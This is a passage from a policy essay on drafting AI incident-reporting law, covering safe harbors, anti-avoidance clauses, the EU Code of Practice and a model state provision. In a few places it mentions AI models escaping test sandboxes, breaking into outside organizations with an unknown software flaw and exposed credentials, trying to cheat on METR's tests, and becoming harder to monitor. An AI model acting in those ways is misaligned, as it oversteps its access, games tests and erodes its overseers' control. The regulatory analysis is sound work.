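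A quarterly report may also come almost three months after an accident. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the developer send a simple notice first and a full account once it has dealt with the problem, or earlier if officials ask. The full account could cover how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the model had, which safeguards were off, how long detection took and whether anything similar had happened before. None of these questions depends on how the developer trained the model. In July, officials could have used the answers to judge whether OpenAI's models had shown a surprising ability or had escaped from a badly built sandbox.

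### The costs of reporting more

A broad duty to report incidents could overwhelm a small office. If six developers each reported 80 incidents a year and an official spent two days on each, the work would take 960 days, or between four and five full-time staff. California could afford that, but the number of reports would grow as developers run more agents, and it depends heavily on what counts as an incident. METR found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests, so a duty to report every such attempt could produce thousands of reports about something officials already understand. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency narrow the list of reportable events as particular ones become familiar.

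Confidentiality is a harder problem because different readers need different information. The July models used an unknown flaw in another company's software, and publishing the details before that company had fixed it would have helped attackers. SB 53 avoids this by sending incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but a report that stays there doesn't help others protect themselves. OpenAI found in its review that the models had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on other services, and the owners of those accounts needed to know quickly. Some state laws also limit the sharing of what developers report about internal use. Arnold and Llerena criticize these limits because the federal government is better placed to deal with threats to national security.

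The most troublesome drawback is that a duty to report what a company finds gives it a reason to look less. Suppose two developers each have 80 incidents a year. One monitors all of its internal testing and reports 80, while the other monitors a tenth of its own and reports eight. The careless developer looks ten times safer and has made fewer admissions that could be used against it in court. Other companies will have noticed that OpenAI's figure of more than 80 now appears in a lawsuit against it, although the state is also suing partly because OpenAI allegedly withheld details.

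Arnold and Llerena propose setting minimum requirements for the assessments and letting companies combine or anonymize some reports. The monitoring duty that OpenAI proposed would also help if the law set a minimum amount of monitoring. Developers could also state what share of their internal testing they monitor. If one company reported eight incidents and another reported 80, officials could then tell which had monitored more of its testing.

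## Drafting that combines principles, specific minimums and revision

A good incident-reporting requirement describes broadly what to report and sets a fixed deadline. Lawyers have several standard ways to combine principles and rules like this, most of them long used in tax, securities or company law.

### Seven devices

Suppose a law requires only that developers test their models adequately for dangerous abilities. Drafters could add any of these devices to it:

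| Device | What the drafter adds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause | The aim is to find dangerous abilities before anyone can misuse them. | A court can use it to choose between two readings |
| General duty with minimums | Testing must cover at least hacking and biology. | Officials can check the minimums quickly, and the duty covers the rest |
| Safe harbor | A developer that follows the regulator's protocol has tested adequately. | Developers that want certainty can have it |
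| Rebuttable presumption | Less than two weeks of testing is inadequate unless the developer shows otherwise. | The developer has to produce the evidence |
| Anti-avoidance clause | Officials may ignore any step a developer took mainly to escape this duty. | Staying just outside the wording may not work |
| Comply or explain | A developer must follow the protocol or publish its reasons for not doing so. | Companies can depart from the protocol openly |
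| Outside verification | An independent auditor must confirm that the tests took place. | Someone besides the developer sees the evidence |

A law can use the same test as a minimum or as a safe harbor, with opposite effects. A developer that skips a required minimum test has broken the law, and one that runs it may still have to do more. Running a safe-harbor test is enough to comply, but a developer that skips it can still show that it tested adequately in some other way.

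Purpose clauses help only when the text is unclear. SB 53 counts loss of control over a model only if someone is hurt. A purpose clause could not have changed that requirement after the Hugging Face break-in, but it might have helped the state argue that the incident met the vaguer test of "materially increased" risk.

"Comply or explain" comes from British company law, where it has applied since the early 1990s to matters such as the number of independent directors a company should have. Studies have found that companies often explain their departures in stock phrases, and sometimes don't explain them at all.

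Tax law has the most experience with anti-avoidance clauses. Canada has had a general one since 1988. In a 2023 case, *Deans Knight*, a company had about $90 million of unused tax deductions. Under Canadian law, it would lose them if anyone took control of the company. The law defined control by votes, so an investor bought only 35% of the voting shares and used a contract to decide almost everything the company did. Canada's Supreme Court ruled that this defeated the purpose of the rule. By then the court had decided six cases under the clause, and the government had won four.

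Courts can enforce such a clause, but this ruling came about 15 years after the deal. For most of that time the clause carried no penalty of its own, so a company that lost mainly had to pay the tax it had tried to avoid. Canada added a penalty of 25% of the tax benefit in 2024. Britain's version, from 2013, covers only arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as reasonable, and tax officials must ask an independent panel for its opinion before using it. These limits give companies fairer notice but mean the rule doesn't cover milder avoidance.

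The value of outside verification depends on who chooses the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with several hundred factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. Illinois will let AI developers hire their own auditors, as factories did under Gujarat's usual system.

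### Starting with principles and adding rules

Schuett and colleagues proposed in 2024 that lawmakers combine principles and rules over time. Developers would first have to follow broad principles, along with a few rules where the right behavior was already clear. Regulators and outside parties would closely monitor compliance, and governments would urgently hire people who could do this. The law would probably become more rule-based as safety practices matured. For each requirement, lawmakers would ask what its maximum level of detail should be and who should supply that detail.

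The proposal assumes that risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are new. It assumes that developers are best placed to invent better practices, but that their interests differ from the public's. It also assumes that regulators have little expertise or information and are better at judging what companies do than at writing detailed rules, and that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

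Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better if some of these assumptions are wrong, so the list also shows when to add them. That time can differ between requirements. For example, testing a model's hacking ability before release is now common enough for a law to require it outright, but nobody has a comparably settled way to test whether a model can safely design its successor.

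The assumption about regulators is the least convincing. A regulator that lacks the expertise to write a rule may also lack the expertise to judge a developer's choices. It can borrow experts for the few months it takes to write a rule, but it has to judge developers' choices repeatedly. Schuett and colleagues do ask for more capacity, but the European and Californian offices are still building it two years later.

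Regulation can also become less rule-based over time. Schuett and colleagues note that American nuclear regulation began with detailed rules and later relied more on principles. Engineers had become better at estimating the chance of an accident, so officials could check that risk and not only compliance with instructions.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU has the fullest working example of a layered law. The AI Act sets general duties, such as reporting serious incidents "without undue delay", and a separate Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds detail. For incident reports, the Code sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. The general duty may still apply to incidents that fit none of these categories.

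Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with more than 1,400 participants and 1,600 written submissions, according to the European Commission. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Its signatories commit to creating, following and updating a safety framework, much as large developers must in California. Under *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), they also accept that they will often need methods that are "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This standard rises as methods improve, without an amendment, although a company and a regulator may disagree about what the state of the art is.

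Signing the Code is voluntary, but the European Commission treats signatories differently, concentrating on whether they follow it. Other providers must show that they comply with the Act in some other way, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's and explaining the differences. They may also get more requests for information and for access to their models. In practice, this works like a "comply or explain" rule. Following the Code helps a provider demonstrate compliance but doesn't create a legal presumption of it, as formal European standards will once they exist.

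Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 that accept all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It is unclear why the list is shorter. TechInformed reported that xAI signed only the safety chapter and accused the rest of the Code of "overreach". Meta refused to sign any of it, and no major Chinese developer is on the list. Some of the companies that stayed out release models that anyone can download, which makes those models the hardest to supervise after release.

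The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. Signatories can decide whether to sign each new version, and they can withdraw at any time. So a company could reject a stricter update, although it would then have to explain how its own measures compare with the new text. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the safety chapter's authors urged the Commission to present an updating mechanism along with the Code. In its published answers a year later, the Commission still said only that the office "may propose a streamlined process".

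Guidance is also growing under the Code. Commitment 8 covers who inside a company is responsible for risk, and its Measure 8.1 names four responsibilities, which are oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In October 2026, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interpreted the commitment by its wording, context and purpose, and added a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. The American standard on derivatives grew in much the same way. A checklist of responsibilities is at least unlikely to become outdated when training methods change.

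### What enforcement has shown so far

Companies that sign can still be questioned. By mid-October 2026, the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about their models' break-ins at outside organizations. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, how they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

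The incidents also exposed a problem with the Act itself. It generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times report summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Code treats evaluation as continuing throughout a model's life, but the Commission says the Code creates no obligations beyond the Act. If the Act does exempt pre-release testing, improving the Code won't make the Act cover it. Drafters of a layered law should therefore put the broadest wording in the statute, so that the lower layers can build on it.

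Uuk reports an open letter in which three civil society groups and several researchers point to another weakness, that the most demanding European duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. It is too early to judge the whole arrangement, because models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

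### A model provision

The sketch below is for an American state with an office that can write regulations, as New York will have. It combines a spending test with designation to determine which developers are covered.

1. *Purpose.* This law exists so that officials and the public learn of catastrophic risks from general-purpose AI in time to act on them.
2. *Coverage.* The law covers any developer that, together with companies under common control, spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research last year or plans to this year. The office may designate other developers whose AI could cause a catastrophe, and must publish its reasons.
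3. *Content.* A covered developer must tell the office what a careful official would need to know about catastrophic risks from its AI, released or not. The office publishes each report after removing anything that would help an attacker. The report must include at least:
   - what the developer's most capable models can do, and with how much inference compute
   - every source of information or feedback that shaped their behavior
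   - which safeguards the developer switched off, when and why
   - which risk assessments it carried out, and which it skipped
   - what share of its internal use it monitors.
4. *Timing.* Reports are due every quarter. The developer must also send a short notice within 72 hours of learning that a model has got around a limit on its access or entered a computer system without permission. A full account is due within 30 days.
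5. *Verification.* Each year, an auditor whom the office assigns checks a sample of the developer's records, including its spending. The developer pays the office for this.
6. *Safe harbor.* A developer that follows a method the office has published meets the part of clause 3 that the method covers, unless it knows the method has missed a serious danger. Each method expires after two years unless the office renews it.
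7. *Avoidance.* The office may disregard any arrangement that a developer made mainly to escape a duty, if the result would defeat the law's purpose.
8. *Revision.* The office reviews the law every year and may change its figures, deadlines and minimum list by regulation. Each change takes effect after 90 days unless the legislature passes a bill to stop it.

None of the clauses refers to pretraining or training compute. The table shows how the provision would work under the five changes in method and against three ways a developer might try to evade it. The dollar figures are hypothetical.

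| Test | Result | Remaining gap | Cost of closing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning | Works | Developers may describe their scoring vaguely | Auditor's time to compare samples |
| More inference compute | Mostly works | Customers may use far more compute than the developer tested | About $5.5 million per model for larger tests |
| Distillation | Fails for small companies | The office must hear of a company before it can designate it | About $3 million a year for a team that tests new models |
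| Learning after release | Mostly works | A model may change a lot within a quarter | Automatic tests every week |
| AI that builds its successors | Partly works | Staff may not know what shaped the new model | Detailed logs, and experts to read them |
| Splitting a training run | Works within one group of companies | Independent partners may each stay below $1 billion | Wider coverage, or years of litigation |
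| Relabeling a model | Works | A developer may relabel its research spending instead | Auditor's time |
| Skipping an assessment | Partly works | A developer that looks for less has less to report | About $1 million for each test the office orders |

The inference figure assumes that a full set of tests uses $50,000 of computing at the normal budget. Repeating the tests with ten times as much computing costs $500,000, and with 100 times as much costs $5 million. All three rounds together cost $5.55 million, or about 0.6% of a $1 billion research budget. A developer could afford that for each new model, but less easily every quarter. The tests would still not cover a determined customer, who might use 1,000 times the normal budget.

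A company can't avoid coverage by splitting a training run among subsidiaries, because the law counts the whole group's spending. But two unrelated companies that each spend $600 million to train a model together would not be covered, and the avoidance clause wouldn't apply if their real purpose was to share costs. The office could designate them. Drafters could instead count all spending on a joint model toward each partner's total, but this would also cover harmless collaborations.

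Relabeling fails because the report covers all of the developer's AI. Calling a model a "research prototype" or a "minor update" makes no difference.

A skipped assessment is harder to deal with. A developer must list the assessments it skipped, but one that skipped nearly all of them can still file a complete report by listing them. The general duty doesn't help much, since a developer can't report a danger it never found. Drafters could extend the duty to whatever the developer *would* have known if it had run the tests its competitors run, but an official would then have to prove what those tests would have found. It would be simpler to let the office order a particular test. Such an order is a rule for one company, and an official can easily prove that the company ignored it.

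The provision is most likely to fail when AI systems build their successors. If an AI system chose the training tasks and scored the attempts, the developer's staff might not know what shaped the new model. Logs would preserve the evidence, but people would need a long time to read them. Another AI system could read them faster, though officials would have to decide whether to trust it.

### Objections

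The spending test leaves out most small companies, which might otherwise struggle most with vague duties because they can't afford lawyers to interpret them. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can handle uncertainty, but they don't assume this of other developers. A small company that the office designates would still face the full general duty. The law could require only the listed minimums from it, though this would reveal less about some dangerous models. Templates also help small companies comply. The European Code includes a form for documenting a model, and several small companies have signed the code.

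American developers might also challenge the general duty in court as vague or as compelled speech. xAI raised both objections, among others, when it sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, the state's law on training data. Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law, partly because a company can ask the regulator what a provision means. Drafters can strengthen the defense against a vagueness claim by requiring the regulator to answer such questions in writing within 30 days. They could also allow penalties under the general duty only after a warning, though a developer could then ignore the duty until it received one.

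Compelled speech is the more serious problem. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, a state can usually require a business to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement isn't too burdensome. Courts are much more skeptical of laws that make companies give opinions. In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California found parts of two state laws probably unconstitutional. One required social media companies to report how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech. The other required online businesses to assess whether their products might expose children to harmful content. Sending reports only to officials may not solve the problem, because the court objected to the child-safety assessments even though the state would have kept them confidential.

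Both laws concerned people's speech online, so a law about hacking and weapons is easier to defend. Even so, it is safer to require a statement of fact, such as "this model got out of its test environment on May 10", than a judgment, such as "this model poses a low risk". The listed minimums mostly require facts, while the general duty requires judgment about what matters. Drafters should add a sentence that keeps the minimums in force if a court strikes down the general duty, so that the state still has a workable rule.

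Another objection is that people soon do only what a safe harbor describes. American securities law exempts share sales that don't involve "any public offering", a vague phrase that the SEC supplemented with a safe harbor in 1982. Most companies that raise money privately now rely on the safe harbor, although the broader exemption still exists. The same would probably happen under clause 6. The two-year expiry limits the damage from an outdated method, but it also means the office must repeat its work every two years. If the office fell behind, developers would lose the certainty that the safe harbor gave them.

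Finally, developers know the most about the technology, so whoever writes the detail will depend on them. Independent experts led the drafting of the Code and took thousands of comments. The AI Office now chairs a taskforce of signatories to help apply the Code consistently. Companies in such a group have many chances to argue for interpretations that suit them. The office could publish their proposals and invite critics to respond, which would slow its work but make the companies' influence visible.

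### The case for plain rules, revised often

All of these devices add complexity. A legislature could avoid most of it by writing short, exact rules and changing them every year. Developers would know what to do, a small office could enforce the law, and judges would have less to interpret. Rules that require factual disclosures are also the safest kind under the First Amendment.

The costs may also favor this approach. In the earlier hypothetical, a rule cost $2 million to write and saved $100,000 each time someone applied it. Six developers reporting every quarter would apply it 24 times a year, saving $2.4 million. The office could rewrite the rule from scratch every year and still save $400,000 a year, though the savings would shrink as everyone learned what the principle required.

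Some regulators already work this way. In 2021, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered other civilian agencies to fix every software flaw on a list it keeps, usually within a few weeks. CISA adds flaws as attackers start to use them, and it doesn't need a new statute to change the list. The duty stays the same, and the list specifies exactly which flaws agencies must fix.

But the agencies that must fix those flaws have little reason to look for a way around the list, whereas companies that sell chips have reason to look for ways around export limits. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. About a month later, Nvidia had a version for China that exchanged data at 400. Officials rewrote the test after a year, and Nvidia designed another chip to fit the new limits. Each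 revision closed one gap but also gave Nvidia exact limits to design around.

Frequent revision therefore works best for the list of facts that developers report, where a developer gains little by staying just outside the wording. It works less well for the coverage test, because a company that stays just outside that wording can escape every duty. Revision also depends on officials hearing about a new method or danger, and until they do, only a general duty can require a developer to tell them.
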